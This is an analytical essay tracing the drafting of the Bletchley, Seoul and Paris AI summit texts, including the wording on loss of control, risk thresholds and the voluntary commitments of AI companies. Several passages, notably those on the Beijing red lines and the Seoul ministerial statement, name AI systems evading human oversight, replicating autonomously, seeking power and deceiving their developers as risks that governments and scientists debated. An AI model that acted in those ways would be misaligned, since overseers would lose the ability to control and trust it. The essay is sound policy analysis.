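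The list of principles in the declaration's third paragraph has the same origin. It covers the protection of human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias, privacy and data protection. The New Delhi declaration, which the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes in full, has the same items in the same order, including the phrase "appropriate human oversight". The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially given the odd placement of "regulation" between "accountability" and "safety".

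Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, and the European Union, belong to the G20, so more than half of the signatories had accepted these words less than two months earlier. That was a good reason to copy them, since the drafters had a few weeks to satisfy both the United States and China. The G20 passages are the clearest cases of borrowing in the declaration, and they are much longer than any phrase that can be traced to a research paper.

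Other clauses have several possible owners:

- *"Human-centric"* was already in the October draft. The EU describes its own AI policy as human-centric and trustworthy, the OECD's and G20's principles contain similar language, and China prefers "people-centered". The word was common vocabulary by then and cannot be assigned to anybody.
- *Risk classification* appears as an option, since a country's approach "could include" making "classifications and categorisations of risk". The obvious owner is the EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by level of risk. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which the ministry posted on 20 October, in the middle of the nine days, called for "tiered and category-based management". That pair of terms is closer to the declaration's pair than anything in the EU's usual summary of its law. Whoever proposed the clause, others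 hedged it with "where appropriate" and "national circumstances".
- *Codes of conduct* were a project of the G7, which was preparing one for AI developers under Japan's presidency. The signatories merely "note the relevance" of cooperation on them, as one would expect when most of the governments at the table were not in the G7.
- *Capacity building* for developing countries, with the "digital divide" and the "development gap", reflects an old demand of poorer countries in technology negotiations. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were all there to make it. China also made it for them, in an initiative that asked for more "representation and voice" for developing countries.

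The signatories promise four times to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", and the repetition suggests a bargain. "Other relevant initiatives" more likely protected bodies that only some signatories already belonged to, such as the G7's process. The Washington Post interpreted it as a reference to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just announced, but the wording was probably final on 25 October, a day before Sunak's speech on the subject. The British government had wanted follow-up meetings every six months, according to Bloomberg. The declaration mentions only "future international AI Safety Summits" and a hope of meeting again in 2024, although South Korea and France had agreed outside the text to hold summits at roughly six-month intervals.

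### What the main governments wanted

The EU's position is the best reported, and it makes the EU an unlikely opponent of the control sentence. According to documents seen by Bloomberg, the Commission pushed for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and the EU asked for an approach in line with its own legislation, with a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and on the danger of advanced systems getting out of control. Both were already British positions. The collaboration process had been one of the summit's five objectives since 4 September, in almost the same words, so the Commission may have been endorsing the host's plan.

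The American government's public complaint was about scope. On 1 November, while ministers met at Bletchley Park, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. She listed wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and fabricated explicit photographs of women, and said that to many people such threats "also feel existential". The declaration's wording fits that concern. The signatories call issues such as privacy and bias "critically important", and they mention disinformation beside cybersecurity and biotechnology as an area where frontier AI raises concern. Bloomberg's summary of the draft named only cybersecurity and biotechnology, so disinformation may have been added late, and the United States is one of several governments that might have asked for it.

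There was also some rivalry between the two governments. The US government announced its own AI safety institute days after Sunak had announced his, and Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "cut across" the summit. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) also reports that officials on both sides denied any tension. One of them said the British had known about the American institute for months. Competing to lead on AI safety gives a government little reason to object to a sentence about AI systems seeking influence.

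President Biden's executive order of 30 October is more useful evidence. It required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government, and its definition of those models listed evading human control through deception as an example of a serious risk. The Americans were therefore willing to put the subject into a document with legal force. But the order treats evasion as something a model might make possible and doesn't attribute any aim to the model, so an American lawyer could have accepted the danger and still disliked the word "seek", which implies one.

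China's initiative called on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, made the same point at the summit. So China did not object to the subject either. Its initiative treats control as a duty of developers and governments. It also calls for open-source sharing, respect for national sovereignty and a role for the United Nations, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries. A Chinese negotiator would probably have worried more about a British-led club of rich countries setting the rules than about one sentence on what AI systems might do. The declaration's promises to use existing forums and to be "inclusive", a word that occurs six times in the text, would have helped ease that worry.

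India's views on the control sentence are not on the public record. India signed the Bletchley Declaration, its G20 declaration supplied some of the text, and it shared the developing countries' interest in access to the technology, but these facts are consistent with almost any position on loss of control.

No published source identifies who softened the sentence. The candidates are 28 countries and the EU, and there is useful evidence about only three of them. The evidence suggests, however, that the change came out of the negotiation. On 25 October, the date of the final version in the Austrian parliament's register, the British government published the discussion paper with the sentence about influence still in it. If British officials had decided that the sentence was bad science, they could have cut it from both documents. They kept it in the paper they controlled, though they labelled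 that paper as neither policy nor the reviewers' view, and it was dropped from the text that other governments had to accept.

"Loss of control" likewise appears in texts that Britain issued alone, namely the British introduction, the discussion paper and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The declaration has only "issues of control". That milder phrase was already in the draft of 16 October, so British officials may have toned down their own wording before anyone complained.

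The softening may also have reflected scientists' advice. Other governments have scientific advisers, and many AI researchers in 2023 thought the danger of AI systems seeking influence was remote or confused. Even the British paper treated loss of control as hypothetical. Declaring it one of the most significant risks meant taking a side, and a delegation may have refused on the advice of researchers who disagreed with Bengio. Nothing shows that this happened, but it is consistent with the known facts, as is the account in which diplomats weakened a sentence that scientists wanted.

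### What came too late

The two best-known interventions by scientists that autumn came just before and just after 25 October, when officials were due to settle the wording. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper by Bengio, Hinton and about twenty other researchers, came out on 24 October. It warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems, and asked the big companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. On 31 October, after the EU had voted, a group of Chinese and Western scientists published a joint statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio had convened the meeting with Stuart Russell and two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The statement recommended, among other things, that governments register models above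 a certain capability threshold.

Publication dates do not fully settle the matter, because scientists can talk to officials before they publish, and Bengio and David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, were already working with the Taskforce. Changes to the text are better evidence. If these researchers had been influencing the negotiators in the last ten days, the language on control should have become stronger, or at least stayed the same. Instead it became weaker, and the declaration contains neither a spending target nor a register of models. Any influence they had on the wording came earlier, through the British government's own drafts.

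The Ditchley statement is the more interesting near miss. In it, respected scientists from China and the United States, which were both represented at the summit, agreed that AI could escape human control. If they had published it in September, a British negotiator could have shown it to a hesitant delegation, though it is impossible to know whether that would have helped.

The government's four consultation events also had little chance to affect the text, since the first took place only days before the date on the leaked draft and the last was on 25 October.

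Advisers from think tanks had more time. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that staff of the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank he then led, had worked with the British government "behind the scenes". He took partial credit for the idea of an international panel of experts, for advice on setting up an AI institute, and for arguing that developers should test advanced models before releasing them. He did not claim credit for any sentence of the declaration, and he probably would have if Carnegie had contributed one, since he was writing to show how useful it had been.

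Cuéllar, who chaired one of the summit's sessions, also appears to have confused two of its texts. He wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed a commitment to testing models before release. The declaration that China signed calls for developers to do safety testing but doesn't require it before release. According to the British chair's summary, "a number of countries" agreed to pre-release testing with the companies in a separate statement a day later, on 2 November.

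The eight roundtables of 1 November took place when the declaration was already public or about to be, so they did not affect its wording. They do indicate what participants would say when nobody had to sign. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries. The summary by Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who chaired the roundtable on loss of control, was more explicit than the declaration about reasons for both reassurance and concern. It described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and called it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evaded human oversight. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, and raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier AI development. The declaration contains none of this. Negotiators seeking wording that every government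 could sign had removed the claim that AI systems might seek influence, so they did not have to state how likely that was.

Delegates also argued about subjects that the declaration omits. According to Cuéllar, most people in the AI safety community thought that releasing powerful models openly was a serious risk, while a few defended it on principle. China's initiative had asked for AI to be available "under open-source terms". The words "open source" do not appear in the declaration, most likely because no sentence on the subject would have satisfied everybody.

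Even "frontier", the term that had fared best, met an objection on the first day of the summit. Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, complained that "frontier model" had no basis in AI research and asked for language that was "more scientific, more rigorous". Gil was both a scientist and a company executive, and IBM was not a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, so his complaint weakens the idea that industry as a whole was behind the word. By the time he spoke, the text had been closed for a week and 28 countries had accepted the term, which officials in Seoul would soon be able to cite.

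The last of the researchers' three terms, "thresholds", appears in neither the declaration nor any published extract of the draft. Thresholds came up only in the summit's discussions. The roundtable on company policies had "defining risk thresholds" on its agenda, and on 2 November participants discussed whether models above certain capability thresholds should have to pass through "gates" before release. Cuéllar, who attended the closed session with Sunak, Harris and the heads of the AI companies, listed how to define such thresholds among its most daunting questions. The British chair's summary included defining them among the "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to take up at the next summits.

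## Thresholds at Seoul, November 2023 to May 2024

The Bletchley Declaration did not mention thresholds, but two of the Seoul texts did. On 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for their own models. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex that leaders agreed on 21 May, deals with cooperation between safety researchers and does not mention thresholds.

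### What ministers and companies promised

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify "thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Mitigations are safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or protecting its files from theft. They also planned to define the capabilities "that could pose severe risks". They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, but did not commit to adopting any.

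The companies went further in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it had chosen its thresholds and giving examples of intolerable risk.

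A risk can be severe without being intolerable, as climbing Everest is for many people. The ministers agreed to work out when a risk would be severe, but only the companies promised to decide when it would be intolerable, each for its own models. Governments therefore promised less than the companies, although they have the power to forbid the companies' models.

| | Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May |
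|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | governments, working with companies, civil society and academics | each company, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government |
| What a threshold marks | risk that would be "severe" without safeguards | severe risk that would be "intolerable" without safeguards |
| Place of capabilities | governments define the dangerous ones separately | one permitted way to define a threshold |
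| What happens above a threshold | not stated | further safeguards or, in the extreme, no development or release |
| Due before the French summit | proposals | a published safety framework |

The ministers at Seoul wrote only of identifying risk thresholds, but British ministers described the promise more boldly. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries would develop "shared risk thresholds". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". By the summer the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, was also describing the ministers' commitment as "setting" risk thresholds, in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

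### Thresholds of risk and thresholds of capability

Neither text contains the phrase "risk threshold" or "capability threshold", so readers have to work out which kind of threshold each refers to. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguished risk thresholds, which are based on the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are based on a model's abilities.

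Aviation rules illustrate the difference between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows no more than one failure per billion flight-hours of the kind that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. That limit is a risk threshold, while a rule that any airliner with more than 19 seats must carry a flight attendant is closer to a capability threshold, because it requires a precaution based on a feature that anyone can check.

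By these definitions, the ministers promised risk thresholds. They treated capabilities as one kind of evidence about risk, along with safeguards, likely misuse and the setting in which people use a model. They also named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping "non-state actors" to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. But they did not set a level or a safeguard for either. Like the longer list that Shevlane and colleagues had published a year earlier, theirs contained dangerous capabilities that governments would still have had to turn into thresholds.

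A note at the end of the companies' text, which otherwise seems to be about risk, allows thresholds to be based on "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other factors. A company could therefore meet the commitment with capability thresholds alone. That suited the companies that already had policies, since those policies depended mainly on capabilities. It also meant that two companies could both meet the commitment with thresholds that nobody could compare.

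Neither text includes a third kind of threshold, one based on computing power. By May 2024 the United States had written such a threshold into its rules at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU had done the same at 10<sup>25</sup>. Officials already knew the word "threshold", so its appearance at Seoul is weak evidence that scientists put it there. The kind of threshold is more informative, because a delegation that simply carried over its own law would have proposed one based on computing power.

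### The EU's dates

The best public record of the negotiation is again the EU's. On 8 May the European Commission showed a working party of member states drafts of the three government texts and asked for written comments. It filed revised versions on 13 May. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) records that the revisions reflected the delegations' comments. According to the same document, the Commission said it merged two steps of the usual procedure because the organisers had told it "only at a late stage" that they wanted governments to sign anything.

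The Council's secretariat planned for ministers to approve the texts on 21 May, the first day of the summit. It asked the member states to let the Commission accept further changes until then, as long as these did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". The Bletchley wording had been final a week before that summit, but the Seoul wording was still open. At least the title of the ministers' text changed in the last nine days. The Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) lists it as a "Ministerial Joint Statement", without the final title's reference to safety, innovation and inclusivity.

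The same register marks all three texts "LIMITE", so the public cannot check whether the sentence about thresholds was in the 8 May version or a delegation added it in the following days. It was probably in the text by 13 May, since a new promise of joint proposals would have been a substantive change. Anything that influenced the sentence had most likely reached the negotiators by then.

The EU file does not include the companies' commitments. The member states had no formal say over them, and the two promises about thresholds probably came out of separate negotiations.

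### Scaling policies and the British paper

Tying safeguards to a model's tested abilities became company policy in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into "AI safety levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. If tests show that a model has the abilities of a higher level, the company must put that level's protections in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. That month ARC Evals, the testing team that later became the independent organisation METR, proposed that developers in general adopt such policies. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The other thirteen signatories had nothing as detailed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety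 Policies* (2024).

British officials took up the idea within weeks. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published that October just before the Bletchley summit, lists nine practices for AI companies, with "responsible capability scaling" first. The name adds one word to "responsible scaling", the phrase Anthropic had introduced in the name of its own policy only a month earlier, so officials are very unlikely to have thought of it independently.

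They broke the practice into seven steps:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing and releasing it.
2. Set "risk thresholds" in advance.
3. Commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and release.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
6. Share the details with governments and other companies.
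7. Set up internal accountability and outside checks.

The companies at Seoul promised to assess risks, set thresholds, explain their safeguards, and stop if the safeguards were not enough, in that order. They then promised accountability and openness towards governments and others. The British paper follows the same sequence. The British officials also wanted thresholds precise enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had reached one, and the companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess" this. Both texts refer to the "residual" risk left after safeguards. Each of these points is ordinary in risk management, but the shared sequence makes the British paper the most likely model for the commitments.

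Anthropic and ARC Evals had based their thresholds on what a model could do. British officials borrowed the idea but called their triggers "risk thresholds", and gave as an example a level of risk, "for instance, cyberattacks or fraud", that a release must not create. They linked these thresholds to dangerous capabilities, and later in the same paper wrote of "capabilities thresholds" without explaining the difference. They also suggested a test from British safety law, that a company should reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The shift from capability to risk, the main difference between the scaling policies and the Seoul texts, therefore happened in London seven months before Seoul. It probably came from officials who were used to regulating risk.

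The paper's acknowledgements show that researchers had a chance to influence it. Officials thanked ten contributors for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices. They included the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals; the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Markus Anderljung worked; the Ada Lovelace Institute; and the RAND Corporation. AI companies also saw the document before publication. The acknowledgements are better evidence of access than anything in the Bletchley record, but they don't show who proposed thresholds. Nor do they show whether the idea came from Anthropic or ARC Evals, which both published it in the same month.

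A week later the Bletchley participants left thresholds for the next summits. By May 2024 one of the two governments running the Seoul summit had been writing about thresholds for seven months. Its agenda is therefore the immediate explanation for the promise at Seoul, but researchers had helped to form it.

The spelling in the Ministerial Statement is also weak evidence of British involvement in the drafting. The copy on the website of Japan's communications ministry uses American spelling throughout ("recognize", "organizations", "data centers"), except for one "recognise" in the closing paragraph, which promises proposals on thresholds. An Australian, Indian or EU official would also have spelled it that way, and it could be a typing slip.

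### The red lines from Beijing

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists held the second of their International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The first was the October meeting at Ditchley Park. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists agreed on five "red lines". No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers about any of this.

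The meeting had unusually good connections to governments. The newsletter AI Safety in China, published by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that the 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and British government officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This account comes from the organisers' side, and officials rarely tell eminent visiting scientists that they are uninterested.

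The statement came out two months before the EU saw the Seoul drafts, so it could have been a source, but it does not fit the threshold clause well. Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, whereas both Seoul texts set limits that apply only when safeguards are missing or inadequate. The scientists did mention thresholds when they asked governments to register models above "certain compute or capability thresholds", but the ministers promised neither a register nor thresholds of either sort.

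The Beijing statement is a better match for the ministers' sentence about human oversight. The scientists had written that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers named "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as a way for a model to evade oversight. Both statements use the words "without explicit human approval" about the same behaviour. The British government's October paper had described this behaviour without mentioning approval, so somebody added that condition between October and May. Four fairly common words cannot prove copying, but officials from one of the host governments had reportedly signed the Beijing statement, so it is plausible that the wording came directly from it.

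The other half of the ministers' phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation", was ARC Evals' term. British officials used it in their own papers in 2023, but the Bletchley Declaration did not include it. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries signed a text that contained it. No other specialist phrase in the summit texts can be traced so completely from a small group of researchers, through one government's documents, to wording that other governments accepted. "Capability or propensity", in the same sentence of the Seoul text, reflects the distinction Shevlane and colleagues drew between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do.

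Arms-control diplomats, rather than scientists, almost certainly supplied the passage about weapons. Its terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" follow the language of UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cite and which the Council adopted in 2004 to keep such weapons away from terrorists. Two of the five red lines, on cyberattacks and power-seeking, have no counterpart among the severe risks the ministers described.

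### The scientific report and the article in *Science*

The interim edition of the international scientific report that Bengio had agreed to chair after Bletchley came out on 17 May 2024, four days after the EU filed the revised Seoul texts. Negotiators could have used the published edition only for a last adjustment.

Negotiators could have seen drafts of the interim edition. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had nominated members of the panel that advised on the report, and its secretariat was in Britain's AI safety institute, part of the department that was helping to run the summit. Bengio was also willing to show officials unfinished work. In November 2024, about two months before the final edition was published, he presented a draft of it to an expert group at a meeting that government delegates were welcome to attend, according to a meeting summary by OECD (2025). At least one negotiator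 very likely read a draft of the interim edition in spring 2024.

But the report is an unlikely source for the threshold promise. It assessed evidence and avoided recommending policies, and it used the term "general-purpose AI". The ministers wrote about "frontier AI", even in the sentence welcoming the report, where they praised its work on "the risks associated with frontier AI". If officials had been taking their language from Bengio's drafts, they would probably have adopted "general-purpose AI" first.

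If the drafts had any effect, it more likely shows in the ministers' caution. The ministers twice called for more "empirical data" about certain risks, once in connection with highly autonomous models. Bengio's report had found that experts disagreed about several risks, mainly because they had different expectations of how fast AI would improve. A minister who had read this would have had good reason to ask for more data, though a government that simply wanted to delay would have asked for the same thing.

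On 20 May, the day before the summit, Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty others published an article in *Science* asking companies for "if-then" commitments to take particular safety measures if they found particular dangerous capabilities in their models. Sixteen companies signed something close to this a day later, but that text must have been ready when the article appeared. The article was a revised version of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper public since October, so its general argument could have reached officials much earlier. By then, however, the scaling policies and the British paper already contained the idea in more usable detail. The publication date was probably chosen more to get the summit's attention than to change its texts.

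| Possible source | Date | Could it have reached the drafters? | Closest match at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and ARC Evals' proposal | September 2023 | yes | companies' safeguards at set levels; "autonomous replication and adaptation" |
| *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | October 2023 | yes, a host government wrote it | thresholds of risk, and the order of the companies' promises |
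| Beijing red lines | March 2024 | yes, through officials reported to have signed | "without explicit human approval" |
| Interim scientific report | 17 May 2024 | only as a draft | calls for more evidence |
| Article in *Science* | 20 May 2024 | only through its October version | companies' commitments in general |

### Who wrote the companies' commitments

The published commitments name the sixteen companies that accepted them, but not the people who wrote them. The British and South Korean governments announced the list together. British officials seem to have drafted the text using American material and then negotiated it with company lawyers.

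The American material is the list of "current best practices" near the beginning. It follows, clause by clause, the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023, from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to labelling AI-made images and helping with the world's "greatest challenges". Fifteen companies had accepted the American list by the Seoul summit, so it was safe to repeat. The list uses the American spellings "incentivize" and "prioritize", while the rest of the text has "organisations" and "behaviours".

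The definition of frontier AI comes from the British paper of October, with "or systems" added and "today's" removed. "Intolerable" may also be British in origin. Britain's health and safety regulator has long sorted industrial risks into intolerable, tolerable if they cannot reasonably be reduced further, and broadly acceptable. But American standards also refer to "risk tolerance", so the word is at most weak evidence of a British source.

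Other clauses protect the companies. The companies may withhold information that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", they consult governments "as appropriate", and their approach "may evolve in the future" as the science changes. An official has little reason to volunteer such exceptions, so the companies had probably seen an early version and asked for them. They had also seen the October paper before publication.

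Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* quoted METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that international agreement on red lines was "vital". She was the person outside government and industry most likely to claim some credit, but she did not say that METR had contributed to the text. Bengio was pleased with the companies' pledges too, and said that regulation would have to follow, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

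### Who signed, and why China did not

Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Twenty-five of the 28 countries at Bletchley signed the ministers' text, as did Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign it, though the EU's signature covered Ireland indirectly. New Zealand accepted the Seoul wording on severe risks five months before it joined the vaguer Bletchley Declaration.

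China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul and took part in the ministers' meeting, but it "is not part of the agreements", according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). British officials confirmed that China had joined the safety discussions but did not say why it had not signed. No public Chinese statement explains this either.

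The Chinese government probably did not object to thresholds. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed the companies' commitments on the first day, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the red lines in March. The company would probably not have signed in front of an international audience if its government had objected. Chinese officials had also heard the scientists' red lines in Beijing without any reported complaint.

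The forum is a likelier reason. In a speech on 24 March, the vice minister Wu Zhaohui, who had represented China at Bletchley, mentioned China's own governance initiative and a new UN resolution on AI, but apparently not the Bletchley Declaration. AI Safety in China suggested that the omission could reflect a general preference for UN-led processes. China had co-sponsored the resolution, which the United States had introduced. At Seoul, the main declaration came from the United States, several of its allies, Singapore and the EU, and the ministerial text relied on cooperation between "our AI safety institutes", though China had no such institute. This arrangement looks much like the "exclusive groups" China's initiative had warned against.

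China's absence may have made the wording easier to agree on. The ministers accepted that a model could have a "propensity to evade human oversight". This is close to a claim removed at Bletchley, that AI systems may seek more influence for themselves, and may suggest that China was among the governments that wanted the claim removed. But China could have objected to the summit rather than the claim, and six months of testing at the new institutes may have changed other governments' minds.

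### What happened to the promised proposals

The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 to discuss how governments could enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The dialogues continued in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

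The companies had a deadline at the Paris summit, and most took some steps to meet it. More companies joined the commitments before the summit. But METR's updated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still lists four of the original sixteen signatories as having no published framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

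Where frameworks exist, their thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody could measure. The Seoul texts encouraged this vagueness, because governments signed them before ministers had agreed what "severe" meant, and companies could copy the word into their frameworks.

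The governments' main activity moved to the OECD. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. Forty-five people or organisations took part. Meanwhile, Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 experts to complete a survey, and 166 completed at least part of it.

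The experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to check them, and that a company should report it publicly if a model crossed one. They disagreed about how to choose a particular threshold, how many levels to have, and what a company should do after crossing one, all of which a government would need to settle to write a proposal. Many also warned that nobody had a reliable method of estimating the risks. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that this may have made thresholds look more popular than they were.

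The ministers promised proposals on risk thresholds when researchers had written very little about them for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addressed how much risk is acceptable, but it came out on 20 June, a month after the summit. The OECD group drew on it for its survey. Officials had taken the idea of capability thresholds from researchers, but they made their promise on risk thresholds first, and researchers then tried to work out how to keep it.

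When the OECD's experts discussed the preliminary results on 14 November, some questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. They pointed out that a speed limit makes sense because danger rises sharply above a certain speed, and it was not clear that AI works the same way. Others wanted to separate the size of a risk, which scientists can try to measure, from the amount of risk a society should accept, which depends on values. Ministers are better placed than researchers to answer the second question, but the ministers at Seoul had left it out.

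By the end of 2024 the 27 governments had not published a joint proposal. In *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit, the Brussels think tank CFG urged them to adopt interim thresholds, even imperfect ones, arguing that waiting for better science was more dangerous. Britain's institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds at the summit in February 2025, with guests from the nuclear and aviation industries. Ministers had hoped to bring proposals to Paris, but the organisers wrote afterwards that the discussions there had "started this urgent process".

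## The Paris statement, draft by draft

The ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on thresholds to the Paris summit of February 2025, but the statement that governments signed there doesn't mention thresholds, frontier AI or loss of control. The hosts may have deleted these terms during the negotiations, or no draft may have included them. A deletion would suggest that some government or company objected to them. If the terms were never there, the officials who planned the summit decided much earlier to leave them out.

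### The versions that became public

On 13 December, Hersey (2024) described the earliest known draft in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, written for MLex, a news service on regulation. The organisers hoped for international agreement on a system of AI governance and expected to create a global forum for it, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes.

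According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts of the statement to a working party of member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted a "final version", revised to take account of those comments. The Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave governments until noon on 6 February to answer yes or no, and they could no longer propose wording.

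Several people had meanwhile passed a draft dated 30 January to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, which reproduced it in full in *Leaked*. The text that the Élysée released on 11 February is almost the same. The organisers replaced "XX" countries with "over 100", and the published version has footnotes that the newsletter's copy lacks, including a list of nine countries that founded a platform for public-interest AI. Transformer described the two texts as identical in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which is true of everything they contain on safety.

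| Version | Safety | Frontier AI, loss of control, thresholds | AI safety institutes | Earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reported on 13 December 2024 | unknown | unknown | the network contributes to a new forum on governance | unknown |
| Undated early draft, quoted by MLex after the summit | a "modest mention" | none reported | the network's work included | "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" |
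| Draft dated 30 January 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | none | none | "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" |
| Version filed on 7 February | as on 30 January | none | none | as on 30 January |
| Published text, 11 February | as on 30 January | none | none | as on 30 January |

The first two rows may describe the same document. If they don't, the undated draft was probably written between mid-December and late January, since its stronger wording was gone by 30 January.

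### From monitoring to noting

The clearest loss concerns the voluntary commitments that companies made at Seoul. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the early draft with the published statement. In the draft, governments committed themselves to "a clear monitoring" of progress on the commitments. In the published text they only "note" them, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist. Monitoring would have meant checking, for example, whether each company had published the safety framework it had promised and whether the framework set any thresholds.

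The later wording also omits the name of the promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. That was the one place in the statement where the word "frontier" would have been hard to avoid. The early draft may have given the full name, since Hersey replaced part of the quotation with a bracketed word, but he did not report that it did.

The summit programme was no stronger than the text. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, complained that the organisers had left out any follow-up by the companies. According to CSIS, even the companies that had published frameworks did not present them at the summit.

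The institutes' network disappeared from the text although its members were still at work. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, officials preparing the summit had a "Trust in AI" track on improving the network, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. The network also held its second meeting in Paris during the summit. The organisers therefore had up-to-date material on all three subjects, so the omission was not due to a lack of anything to report.

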